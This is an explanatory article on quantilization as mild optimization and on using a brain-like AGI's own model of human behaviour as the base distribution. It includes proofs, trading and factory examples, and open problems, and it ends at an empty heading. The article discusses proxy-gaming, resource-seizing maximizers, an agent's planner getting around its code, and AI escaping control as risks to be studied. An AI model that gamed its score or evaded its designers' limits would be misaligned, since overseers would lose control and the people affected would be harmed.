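# Quantilization with a brain-like agent's own model of human behavior

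## What are quantilization and brain-like AI, and how might they fit together?

Quantilization is a decision rule meant to keep AI agents from pursuing their goals in extreme ways. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of it. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in a 2015 paper. Brain-like AGI is hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would use learning and planning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written at length about how such a system might work and go wrong. The two ideas might fit together because a quantilizer needs a good model of what people do, and a brain-like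 agent would have to learn one anyway.

### Why maximizing a flawed score goes wrong

Theorists often model an ideal agent as a maximizer. Its designers supply a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent estimates the average utility it can expect from each available action and takes the action with the highest average. How well this works depends on whether the utility function covers everything the designers care about, and for any goal of real interest it probably doesn't.

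Taylor's example, in the abstract that MIRI's *New paper* reprints, is an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The agent could cause a crash without malfunctioning. Its score includes only money, so a plan that earns slightly more by wrecking the market ranks above one that leaves the market alone. Money here is a proxy utility, a score that stands in for what the designers want and may omit things they care about. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy does not include.

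The gap between the proxy and the real goal hardly matters for a weak agent. A program that can only place small, ordinary orders cannot crash a market, and among those orders the more profitable ones really are better. But an agent has more ways to score well if it ignores the damage its plans do than if it avoids that damage. As it considers more and stranger plans, the top-ranked ones therefore tend to be plans that score well on the proxy without serving the real goal. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks a goal under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure.

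MIRI adds a medical example, in which a system with the goal of lowering cancer rates could succeed by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. It also warns more broadly that a very capable maximizer may have an incentive to seize resources whatever its designers asked for, because control over resources is useful for almost any goal.

To fix this by writing a better utility function, the designers would have to think of every relevant harm in advance, and a maximizer will tend to find the ones they missed. Mild optimization refers to methods that use an imperfect score but avoid searching for the most extreme way to raise it.

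### How a quantilizer chooses

Quantilization is one of these methods. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions that the designers have some reason to trust. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution. Taylor suggests that one possible base distribution is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

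Suppose a thousand human traders would each choose a different strategy for the day, and only the most profitable strategy would cause a crash. A maximizer picks that strategy every time. A program that copies a randomly chosen trader picks it one day in a thousand. A quantilizer with q set to 0.1 picks at random from the hundred most profitable strategies, so it causes a crash one day in a hundred. On the other days, it trades as a very successful human trader would have.

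The fraction q is a share of probability, not necessarily of the list. In the example, the two are the same because every strategy is equally likely. In general, actions fill the slice that q leaves in proportion to how likely people are to take them, so an action that scores very high but that almost nobody would take fills very little of it. An action with zero probability under the base distribution can never be chosen.

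At q = 1 the quantilizer discards nothing and only imitates. As q falls, its choices score better and it behaves more like a maximizer; at q = 0.001 in the trading example, the only strategy left is the crash. Taylor also proved that the tenfold rise in risk at q = 0.1 is the largest possible at that setting, whatever the hidden cost is. Taylor describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function makes the agent more useful than a digital copy of a person, and the base distribution keeps it to safer and more predictable strategies.

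Taylor presents quantilization as a precise version of satisficing, the older idea of settling for any option that is good enough. Satisficing alone doesn't specify which of these options the agent takes, and a plan that crashes the market for an enormous profit is good enough by the agent's own score. Quantilization makes that plan unlikely because it draws at random from what people would do.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody inspects the apples. Quantilization appeals to AI safety researchers for the same reason, since designers could trust a whole class of actions without trusting any single action in it. But the essay doesn't explain where a trusted distribution would come from. This is a serious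 gap because, according to MIRI's own summary, quantilization depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution. The phrase "what a human would do" describes what that distribution contains but not how to obtain it. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### The parts of a brain-like agent

Byrnes made the case for studying brain-like agents in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts, and has revised it through 2026. Nobody has built such an agent. Byrnes predicts what one might be like from a view of how the human brain works, and presents much of the neuroscience as current personal belief rather than the field's consensus.

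In this picture, the brain has two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of fixed circuits that evolution built, and it supplies the drives and rewards that shape the learning. Four components matter for an AI designed the same way.

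The first is the world model, which learns by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. It learns patterns, then patterns among those patterns, until it covers objects, places and other people. None of these patterns are labeled. Some cluster of activity in the model corresponds to "my colleague is about to get up and make coffee", but no programmer put it there or would know where to look for it.

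A planner sits on top of the world model and proposes what Byrnes calls thoughts. A thought can be a memory, an idle reflection or a plan of action. The world model limits what the planner can propose. For example, a person looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but cannot believe they are seeing one. Within those limits, the planner learns from reward which kinds of thought to produce.

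Thought assessors then score each proposal. Each assessor is a learned function that predicts one reaction of the steering subsystem from the current thought. Given the thought "I am going to eat candy now", one assessor predicts a sweet taste. Others predict goosebumps or tears, and one predicts the overall value of the thought, good or bad. Byrnes supposes that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors. They connect learned concepts to circuits that cannot represent those concepts. An article in Asterisk gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The brainstem cannot represent the concept of a scientist, so something must translate the situation into a signal that can trigger an innate reaction.

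The last component is the reward function, together with the fixed code around it. This code takes in the assessors' scores and some direct signals, such as pain, and gives the thought a final value. If the value is high, the thought persists and can start to control behavior; otherwise the planner drops it and produces another. In Byrnes's example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and does whichever felt better.

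Evolution shaped the human reward function, but programmers would write the one in a brain-like AGI, and they could put in whatever they liked. Byrnes's central warning is that the wrong code would produce an agent callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows what the right code is.

It is still unclear how much of this is true of real brains. Asterisk's sympathetic article calls the theory far from validated in its details. It cites as support a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about where one would expect evolution to have stored many special-purpose instructions. Byrnes separately expects that large language models will not scale to true general intelligence and that developers will converge on something closer to the brain's design. Many AI researchers disagree, and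 if they are right, the theory is much less useful for AI safety.

### Joining the two ideas

A brain-like agent has the problem that quantilization addresses. In a passage added to the series in June 2026, Byrnes describes such an agent's learning and planning as maximizing an objective through a combination of reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) and search. The objective comes from the programmers' reward function and the agent's learned assessors. Both can leave things out, so the objective is a proxy utility, and a capable planner will look for whatever scores highest on it.

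Resembling the brain would not make the agent moderate by default either. People stop eating when they are full, but Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, argues in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023) that the brain seems to achieve this through feedback loops, like a thermostat's, rather than anything like quantilizing. These loops raise or lower the importance of food as the body's needs change. Designers who wanted a brain-like quantilizer would have to add the quantilizing themselves.

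The proposal is to get the missing base distribution from the agent's own world model. An agent that lives and works among people has to predict, for example, what a customer will ask for, how a driver will behave at a junction, or what an engineer would try next on a broken machine. If the world model learns to do this anyway, designers wouldn't need to build a separate model of human behavior. They could take the agent's predictions of what a person would do in its present situation as the base distribution, use the thought assessors to rank the candidate actions, keep the top fraction q, and have the agent carry out one of them at random. The planner would then choose among the better things a person might plausibly have done, instead of picking the highest-scoring plan it could invent.

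This combination is an inference from the two bodies of work, and no published design joins them in full. Taylor's paper leaves open how to obtain the base distribution. Byrnes's best-known suggestion for making brain-like agents cautious, in his 2020 post *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, differs from quantilization in that it involves no random draw and no model of what people would do. Byrnes treats a plan as an assembly of many smaller pieces, each with its own predicted reward. The designers could set the value of the whole plan equal to that of its worst piece, so that a single bad association rules it out, with doing nothing as the fallback. This rule relies on the agent already having sound intuitions.

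It is far from obvious that the combination is practical. The agent would have to turn predictions about someone else's behavior into actions it could take itself, and even with a perfect base distribution, somebody has to set q. *Embedded Agency* warns that as designers adjust the equivalent setting in its own account, performance seems to improve while the risk of failure grows, and that failure may be sudden.

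A quantilizer might also build a maximizer, since handing a task to one is an extremely effective way to get it done. This is a standard objection to satisficing agents. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. If the base distribution is human behavior, that reply holds only to the extent that people themselves would seldom build or switch on a maximizer.

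Quantilization's guarantee limits the agent's expected harm to a multiple of the harm expected from acting as people do. If people in the agent's position would sometimes cause a disaster, a limit of, for example, ten times their expected harm may not be very reassuring.

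## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and why?

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting as people do. Taylor proved this bound in a few lines of arithmetic, and it holds however bad the proxy utility is. Taylor also proved that no other decision rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Both results follow from a limit on the agent's choices: it can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is when people act.

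### The definition

Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let U(a) be its expected proxy utility. The designers choose a number q, greater than 0 and at most 1. The quantilizer's distribution, Q, comes from sorting the actions from highest U to lowest and adding up their base probabilities down the list until the total reaches q. Each action included in that total gets probability Q(a) = P(a)/q, and every action below the cutoff gets zero. Dividing by q makes the new probabilities add up to 1, since the included actions have a total base probability of q.

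Often one action straddles the cutoff. It then gets whatever probability is left over. Suppose a trader has five possible strategies and q is 0.1:

| Strategy, best first | Base probability P | Quantilizer's probability Q | Q divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| D | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Strategies A and B together account for 0.07 of the 0.1. Including all of strategy C would bring the total to 0.17, so only 0.03 of its probability counts, and the agent chooses C with probability 0.03/0.1, or 0.30. The agent is more likely to choose B than A, although A scores higher, because people choose B more often.

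A quantilizer needs a rule for ordering actions that are tied at the cutoff. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that Taylor allows any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the leftover probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Under either rule, no action a gets a probability above P(a)/q, so the proofs below hold for both.

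### The cost bound

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the amount by which the proxy utility overstates the action's true value. Assume c(a) is never negative. The proof has three steps.

1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. Actions above the cutoff get exactly this much, an action on the cutoff gets this much or less, and the rest get nothing.
2. Multiply both sides by c(a). Because c(a) is not negative, the inequality keeps its direction: Q(a)c(a) ≤ P(a)c(a)/q.
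3. Add up over all actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side becomes the expected cost of the base distribution, divided by q.

In symbols, Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

These steps don't use the utility function, so the bound holds even if the designers get the function so wrong that the agent ranks the most harmful human actions first. Nobody needs to know the cost function c either, because the same steps work for every non-negative c. Step 2 fails if c can be negative, which would mean that people's actions have hidden benefits the agent might lose.

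The bound also applies to the chance of a disaster. If c is 1 for every action that would cause a disaster and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If a person in the agent's position would cause a disaster with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so with probability at most one in ten thousand.

Putting a number on the harm in the earlier example of the thousand traders illustrates the bound. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely actions causes 1,000,000 units of hidden harm and the others cause none. Imitation then causes 1,000 units of harm in expectation, and a maximizer that ranks the bad action first causes 1,000,000. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is 10,000 units if the bad action is among the 100 it keeps, and zero if not.

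To see what the agent gains in return, suppose the actions have proxy utilities of 200, 400, 600 and so on up to 200,000, in the same units as the cost, and the bad action has the highest proxy utility.

| Setting | Average proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (imitation) | 100,100 | 1,000 | 99,100 |
| q = 0.1 | 190,100 | 10,000 | 180,100 |
| q = 0.01 | 199,100 | 100,000 | 99,100 |
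| q = 0.001 (here, a maximizer) | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | −800,000 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 adds 90,000 in proxy utility and 9,000 in cost. Lowering it again to 0.01 adds 9,000 in proxy utility and 90,000 in cost, which cancels the earlier net gain. Proxy utility can't rise above that of the best action, whereas the possible cost grows tenfold with each tenfold cut in q until only the bad action is left. The best setting is q = 0.1 with these numbers, but it would be different with others. If all the actions had nearly the same proxy utility, the agent would do best just to imitate.

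Carey writes this trade-off as a guarantee on true performance. If people's expected hidden cost is at most k, then the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. Carey says such people demonstrate the task "k-adequately". A good teacher may leave things out of the explicit instructions but has to show them in the demonstrations. For example, a driving instructor may never mention pedestrians, as long as the instructor avoids hitting them when demonstrating.

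To choose q sensibly, designers need some idea of k, and *Embedded Agency* treats how to estimate it as an open question. In the 1,000-action example, an observer who watched 100 independent choices from the base distribution would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the bad action, and might well conclude that people's behavior has no hidden cost. The bound would still hold, but the observer would calculate it by multiplying an underestimate of that cost by ten.

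A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay by Adam Jermyn, goes further and claims that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden harm has an upper limit. The proof requires only that the expected harm under the base distribution be finite. But the lack of an upper limit is still a real difficulty, because designers who cannot limit the harm of a rare action will struggle to estimate the harm to expect from people's actions. Without that estimate, the bound only limits the quantilizer's expected harm relative to that of people.

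### Why no other rule does better

Other rules also satisfy the bound. Pure imitation satisfies it for any q, since its expected cost equals that of the base distribution. A commenter on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers* proposes another such rule, which samples from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, in case the most extreme actions are the dangerous ones. Taylor's optimality theorem is that quantilizing gets the most expected utility of all the rules that satisfy the bound for every non-negative cost function.

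The first half of the proof shows that no such rule can take any action b with a probability greater than P(b)/q. Let R be a rule that satisfies the bound for every cost function, and suppose that it exceeds this limit for some action b. Let the cost be 1/P(b) for b and zero for every other action. The expected cost is P(b) × 1/P(b) = 1 under the base distribution and R(b)/P(b) under R. The latter is more than 1/q, the most the bound allows, which contradicts the assumption. If people would never take b, P(b) is zero, so any positive cost on b alone gives an expected cost of zero under the base distribution and a positive one under R. No multiple of the base distribution's expected cost can then bound R's.

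So R(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action, and the remaining task is to get as much utility as possible under these ceilings. A rule does this by giving the best action all the probability its ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. A rule that gave probability to a worse action while a better one was below its ceiling could move some of that probability to the better one without losing utility. Since the ceilings of the top fraction q add up to exactly 1, the probability runs out at the cutoff, and the resulting rule is the quantilizer.

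The 85-to-95 rule illustrates the theorem. In the example above, it would choose among actions with an average proxy utility of 180,100, which is 10,000 less than the quantilizer's average. If the bad action is at the very top, the rule avoids it and both methods net 180,100. If the bad action is between the 85th and 90th percentiles, the rule nets only 170,100, while the quantilizer avoids the bad action and nets 190,100. The guaranteed result is therefore 180,100 for the quantilizer and 170,100 for the 85-to-95 rule. A reply to the comment makes this point in practical terms, saying that if some of the highest-scoring actions are bad, some of those scoring a little lower probably will be too.

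Designers who knew that the harm was concentrated at the very top could do better by cutting off the top, but the theorem is for designers who lack such knowledge of the cost function. Another commenter on the same post says the theorem fits cases where it is easy to specify a policy known to be safe and hard to specify anything about the cost, except that it is never negative. Designers who know more should use that knowledge, for instance by adding a penalty for crashing the market to the utility function, and the quantilizer's bound then covers the harms they missed.

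### A game against the worst cost function

Taylor also derives the same rule in a second way, by treating the proxy utility as an estimate of the true utility. The estimate's average error over the actions people take is at most k, but its error on any particular rare action may be very large. The designers want to do as well as possible even if the errors fall where they do the most harm.

This makes the problem a game with two players. The designers first choose a distribution over actions, R. An adversary sees R and then chooses any cost function whose expected cost under the base distribution P is at most k. Each unit of cost on action b adds P(b) to the expected cost under P and R(b) to the expected cost under R. The adversary therefore does the most damage by putting cost only on the action with the highest R(b)/P(b), up to the limit k. The expected cost under R is then k times that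 ratio.

The designers can therefore count on R's expected proxy utility minus k times R's highest ratio. The optimality theorem shows that a q-quantilizer gets the most proxy utility for a highest ratio of 1/q. So the best first move is always some quantilizer, and only q remains to be chosen. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, so it acts only if the best quantilizer's guaranteed result is better than inaction.

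A comment on *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* explains the same idea using a set of possible utility functions. For any single action, one of these functions has a sharp downward spike at that action, so an agent that commits to one action does terribly in the worst case. If the agent randomizes over many actions, any one spike affects only a small part of its average utility.

Planning for an adversary makes sense even when nobody is trying to sabotage the agent, because a search for high scores tends to find whatever errors the score has. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose reward signal is false in some situations, such as a robot that receives an inflated reward in the shower. They point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if the environment scattered such errors at random, but in their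 examples the errors coincide with the situations the agent prefers. They compare randomizing to a remedy for Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on typical lists but very slow on certain ones. Programmers who can't assume that lists will arrive in a random order can shuffle them first, so that no particular list is reliably slow to sort.

Everitt and colleagues also quantify the benefit. In the simplest version of their result, an agent explores every situation it can reach, picks one at random from those where the observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. With rewards from 0 to 1, 1,000 situations, and at most one false reward, the best threshold is about 0.97. The theorem assumes that at least 32 situations pass this threshold. The agent then has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the false one, and otherwise earns at least 0.97. On average, it falls short of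 the best possible reward by no more than about 0.06. Two agents that maximize instead of randomizing can fall short by nearly 1 under the same conditions. The base distribution in this result is uniform over situations and isn't based on human behavior, so the result supports the general logic of quantilizing more than it supports any particular human model.

*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* uses quantilization to illustrate this style of reasoning, in which robustness means doing tolerably well against an adversary with limited power. It contrasts this with a Bayesian approach, which would assign a probability to each possible utility function. The Bayesian approach can use more knowledge, since designers may have good reason to think some harms are more likely than others, but it gives no weight to a harm that nobody thought to include. The adversarial approach covers that harm,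 but it also gives up utility to guard against many wildly implausible ones.

### Why a penalty for unlikely actions is not enough

A simpler idea sounds similar to quantilization. To discourage strange plans, the agent could subtract a penalty from each action's score that is larger for actions less likely under the base distribution, and then maximize. It would take the action with the highest value of U(a) + λ log P(a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

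In the 1,000-action example, every action is equally likely, so every action gets the same penalty and the ranking doesn't change. However large λ is, the agent takes the bad action every time and incurs a loss of 1,000,000.

Even when people's actions differ in likelihood and the penalty changes the agent's choice, the agent still takes one action with probability 1, which is 1/P(a) times the base probability P(a). If people would take that action one time in fifty, the agent takes it fifty times as often, and any hidden harm it causes is also fifty times as large in expectation. A strong enough penalty will push the agent towards common actions, but designers can't calculate a limit on expected harm from λ as they can from q.

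The problem gets worse when actions are described in finer detail. A trader may have a 2% chance of buying about 10,000 shares but a far smaller chance of buying exactly 10,342 of them at exactly 11:07. When actions vary continuously, each exact action has zero probability under the base distribution, and a rule that picks a single one has no limit on its expected cost. Carey proves this for every method that chooses one action by maximizing a weighted sum of a score and a measure of similarity to people. As far as Carey knew in 2019, all published algorithms that combined imitation with optimization were variations on this weighted sum. Their designers hadn't built them to cope with errors in the reward.

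A quantilizer needs the random draw for the same reason. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* asks why the agent shouldn't take the 95th-percentile action every time. That would avoid the most extreme action, but an adversary would know exactly which action to make harmful.

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly penalize changes to the whole distribution of behavior instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new system's probability of taking an action and the original system's. The best policy under such a penalty still spreads probability across actions, and another comment on that post notes that it is optimal by its own criterion. But that criterion limits the average log ratio, while Taylor's bound limits the largest ratio.

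The difference can be very large for rare disasters. Suppose people would take some catastrophic action one time in a trillion, and a system takes it one time in a thousand but otherwise copies people perfectly. The system makes the catastrophe a billion times as likely, but its KL divergence from human behavior is only about 0.02 because the change affects so little of what it does. A 0.1-quantilizer's divergence can be as high as 2.3, more than a hundred times as much, but it can make the catastrophe at most ten times as likely.

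Randomness alone isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good situation and many others all lead to a bad one where the reward signal is falsely high. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one, while a soft-max agent takes every action with some probability but favors those that look better. Both end up in the bad situation almost all the time, since nearly every action leads there. The quantilizing agent draws at random from the two situations rather than from the many actions, so it ends up in each half the time and loses only about half as much as the other two.

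The improvement depends on the base distribution. A quantilizer whose base distribution made all actions equally likely would do no better than the other two, because picking actions that way already leads to the bad situation nearly every time. The cost bound would still hold, but it would be a multiple of the base distribution's cost, which is already very high.

### Targeted impact

Under both of Taylor's theorems, a lower q gives better scores but a weaker bound on risk. Taylor's paper also describes a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that might ease this tradeoff. In MIRI's summary, the designers name one limited area that the agent must leave mostly undisturbed, and they allow the agent large effects elsewhere. They may then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in risk.

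It isn't obvious how this variant works. The condition at the end of its section is identical to the one for ordinary quantilization, so it seems to produce the same algorithm. Jermyn, who went through the paper section by section, couldn't follow the argument or see where the improvement would come from, and asked readers for help.

Perhaps the algorithm stays the same and the assumption about the base distribution changes. This is an inference, but it fits both accounts. The cost bound holds separately for every non-negative cost function, so designers can apply it to one kind of harm at a time. Suppose an agent designs a factory beside a river, and the agent's designers want the factory to change the local economy a great deal but leave the river alone. They can apply the bound only to damage to the river. They then need human engineers' plans to be safe for the river on average, but they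 don't need those plans to have little effect on anything else, and the agent can affect the economy as much as its plans allow.

If this is what Taylor meant, the variant makes the guarantee useful for more tasks but doesn't strengthen it. The designers have to decide in advance to protect the river. And at q = 0.01, the expected damage to it could still be a hundred times what a human engineer's plan would cause.

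## Can a brain-like agent turn its predictions of people into actions it could take?

A brain-like agent could probably turn its predictions of people into actions if its only outputs were words. Nobody has worked out how to do this for an agent that also moves a body or operates equipment, and Byrnes, whose picture of brain-like AGI the proposal relies on, gives reasons to expect difficulties.

Suppose a factory that makes plastic packaging costs $20 million a year to run, and its owners ask the agent for a plan to save $1 million. A brain-like quantilizer would have to do four things:

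1. Find the part of its world model that represents what people do.
2. Use it to predict what an experienced factory manager would do with this task, and draw 200 answers.
3. Turn each answer into something the agent could do itself, which here means a draft plan that it could submit.
4. Rank the drafts with thought assessors, keep the best ten, and submit one of those at random.

Keeping ten of 200 drafts sets q at 0.05. The cost bound still holds when the agent draws a limited number of drafts. Suppose one manager in 500 would save money by quietly ending the machines' safety inspections. On average, 200 drafts will include 0.4 such plans. The agent submits any given draft with a probability of at most one in ten, so it submits such a plan at most 4% of the time, which is 20 times the managers' own rate, as the bound allows. But this calculation assumes that each kind of draft turns up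 as often as managers would write it.

### Finding people in the world model

Nothing in the world model is labeled, so a programmer couldn't look up "manager" or "person". Byrnes imagines endless numbered entries, each listing only which other entries tend to follow it.

A commenter suggested to Byrnes that an AI could model human behavior, sort its causes into values, knowledge and everything else, and then keep the values while improving the knowledge. Byrnes replied that even the first step, modeling human behavior, was a hard problem. An AI that learned by predicting online videos would end up with a model of everything in them, including people doing things, balls bouncing and trucks digging. Somebody would then have to identify which piece of the model was human behavior, and Byrnes didn't know how. It isn't even clear what to look for, because a person might correspond to one unit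 of the model, a different unit at each moment, or many much smaller pieces.

Designers could use examples to find the relevant entries in the model. Byrnes describes showing the AI the word "deception", noting which few thousand entries become active, then playing a video of one person deceiving another and looking for the overlap. For the factory task, designers could use managers' reports and footage of managers at work. Byrnes has no strong argument either way about whether this would work, and it's hard to see how anyone would check the result. The model also keeps changing. In a later exchange, Byrnes supposes that it has ten million unlabeled units and a billion connections, and that an agent thinking at human speed would consult and edit it about five times a second. Researchers' map of the model might be out of date by the time they finished it.

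The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful. He conjectures that useful concepts summarize information available in many places at once, as light readings all over a town show that it is daytime. He therefore expects an AI's concepts to be the kind people can recognize. People are about as conspicuous as any pattern in a video archive. If the conjecture is right, the agent would probably have a compact concept of a person, and researchers would be looking for something they already understand.

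A quantilizer might work without anyone finding the concept, though this is an inference. Its designers need samples of human behavior, and they could get some by giving the world model a scene with a person in it and letting it predict what comes next. If the scene shows a manager typing a savings plan, the words the model predicts on the screen are a prediction of human behavior, whichever units produced them. This works well when a person's behavior leaves a separate trace, such as the text of a document. It works less well when the designers have to separate the manager's actions from other predicted events, such as a delivery arriving or a machine breaking down.

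### Asking what a person would do in the agent's place

The scene has to match the agent's situation, which no manager has ever been in. A real manager might spend three weeks on the task, walk around the factory, and ask the machine operators where material is wasted. The most accurate prediction could well be that the manager goes downstairs next, but an agent that can't walk and has an hour to finish can't use that prediction.

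The designers could instead describe a manager who has to work from a desk, with the same accounts, maintenance records and energy bills as the agent. But this changes the base distribution, perhaps for the worse. Managers who have seen only the accounts, and haven't learned from the operators which inspections prevent accidents, may see the inspections as an expense that brings in nothing. If the share of managers who would end the inspections rises from one in 500 to one in 100, the upper limit on the agent's probability of ending them rises from 4% to 20%, because the guarantee is relative to the imaginary person the designers describe.

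Another difficulty is that the agent's planner has learned from reward which kinds of thought to propose. If the designers ask the agent to imagine what managers would do, it may imagine mainly managers whose plans score well. The 200 drafts would then already have been selected for high scores. Keeping the top ten would be a second selection, and nobody would know how strong the first had been.

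To prevent this, the designers would need to sample plans from the world model with the planner's preferences switched off, and accept whatever loss of ability results. Byrnes doesn't describe such a mode, and it may be hard to add. The samples must also have roughly the right probabilities, and they won't if the model is inaccurate or always predicts the most typical plan.

### From watching to doing

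Even a perfect prediction of a manager is about somebody else, so the agent still has to turn it into an action of its own. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that language models do this in a way that brains can't. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If the next letter is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so an observation of what somebody wrote directly becomes a tendency to write the same thing. This is imitative learning, which Byrnes also calls a magical transmutation of observations into behavior, to stress how odd it is.

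A person watching a colleague turn a valve predicts sights and sounds, but to turn it themselves they have to send commands to their own arm muscles. Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate such predictions into commands. He points to an exercise in which the AI researchers Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt show a frame from a film and ask what actions the people in it are performing. The answer is often unclear from the picture. A hand on a valve, for example, could be opening it, closing it or resting on it.

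Byrnes also distinguishes knowing what people do from wanting to do it. Suppose an observer with no social drives sees a man standing in a queue, and learns that he gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to queue only if it already likes ice cream. Byrnes compares watching the man to watching water run over a cliff, which doesn't make anyone want to jump off.

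The series on brain-like AGI describes a closely related open problem, which it calls the first-person problem: how to turn data about what others do into preferences about what the agent itself does. Designers might show an AI labeled videos in which Alice deceives Bob, hoping it will learn to dislike deceiving people, but the AI might instead learn to dislike it when people are deceptive. Byrnes would want to shut down such an AI before it escaped human control, presumably because it would have a motive to control everybody who might tell a lie.

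A quantilizer seems to need only part of a solution to this problem. It wouldn't have to want what managers want, because its code would make it carry out one of the top ten drafts whether or not the draft appealed to it, as long as the planner couldn't get around the code. In the queue example, the observer learns that they could queue too, and what would happen next. A base distribution is made of that kind of fact, so the remaining job is to put the agent in Ahmed's place.

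Byrnes tentatively suggests a way to do this in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last post in his 2024 series on how people understand their own minds. While the AI watches Alice help Bob, researchers might find a structure in its world model that represents one person helping another, with Alice and Bob in the two roles. They could put the AI in Alice's role and its supervisor in Bob's, then edit the AI so that it finds the resulting thought appealing. For the factory task, they would replace the manager with the agent in the thought "the manager submits this plan", and they could skip the edit that makes the thought appealing.

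The method needs tools that can find and change such structures, and an AI whose concept of itself resembles the ordinary human one. Byrnes wrote in a later revision of the brain-like AGI series that the method had little hope of working. The fallback is to let the agent act and to label its actions. Byrnes calls this scary, partly because the actions might be dangerous and partly because the labels can't easily distinguish lying from getting caught lying.

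### Whether brains keep the two apart

Some neuroscientists think that prediction and action are much more closely linked than Byrnes suggests. In conventional theories of movement, the brain starts with a result it wants, such as the sound of a word, and uses an inverse model to work out which commands will produce it. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) describes finding the commands this way as a known challenge for engineers, and researchers are still working on how to recover the movements of the tongue and lips from the sound of speech.

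According to the theory of active inference, the brain's predictions of bodily sensations serve as its motor commands. To grasp a cup, the brain predicts what grasping it would feel like, including the sensations from muscles and joints, and reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match the prediction. In this theory, the brain uses the same model to perceive and to act.

The theory has to explain why people don't copy everything they see. *Reflections on agranular architecture*, a paper on the motor cortex, proposes that the brain gives mismatches in bodily sensation a lot of weight when it acts and very little when it watches. A watcher can then predict that another person's hand will close without closing their own. *The phantastic organ* describes a simulation in which one model both writes and watches writing. The model first moves a jointed arm to trace shapes like letters,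 then receives the sight of the movement without the sensations from the arm, as if another agent were holding the pen.

If brains work this way, designers of a brain-like quantilizer might be able to sample predictions with the weight turned down, then turn it up for the one action the agent selects. Some evidence suggests that watching someone act involves the watcher's own body. *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation* reports an experiment with muscle vibration, which can create the illusion that a limb is moving. The vibration changed how people perceived the timing of someone else's actions. Vibration at 40 Hz, which doesn't create the illusion, had no such effect.

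That falls well short of showing that a watcher's brain holds a full set of instructions for doing what it sees. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate active inference, and that the theory doesn't yet explain how a speaker learns which bodily sensations go with which sounds. An artificial agent may also have nothing that corresponds to a human body. A robot with wheels and a gripper could see a manager climb a ladder to look at a leaking pipe, but no setting of the weights would enable it to climb the ladder itself.

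The robot could learn by practice the actions that its body allows. Triesch (2013), in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, proposes that a learner first watches a tutor and builds a model of how the tutor's behavior looks and sounds. The learner then tries its own actions and receives an internal reward based on how well this model fits the results. A robot might learn to turn a valve this way, since it can turn a valve badly a hundred times without much harm, but it couldn't practice laying off staff. Because the reward is highest for the closest fit, the robot may also learn only one standard way of turning the valve, whereas a base distribution should include all the ways people do it, in the right proportions.

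### How people copy one another

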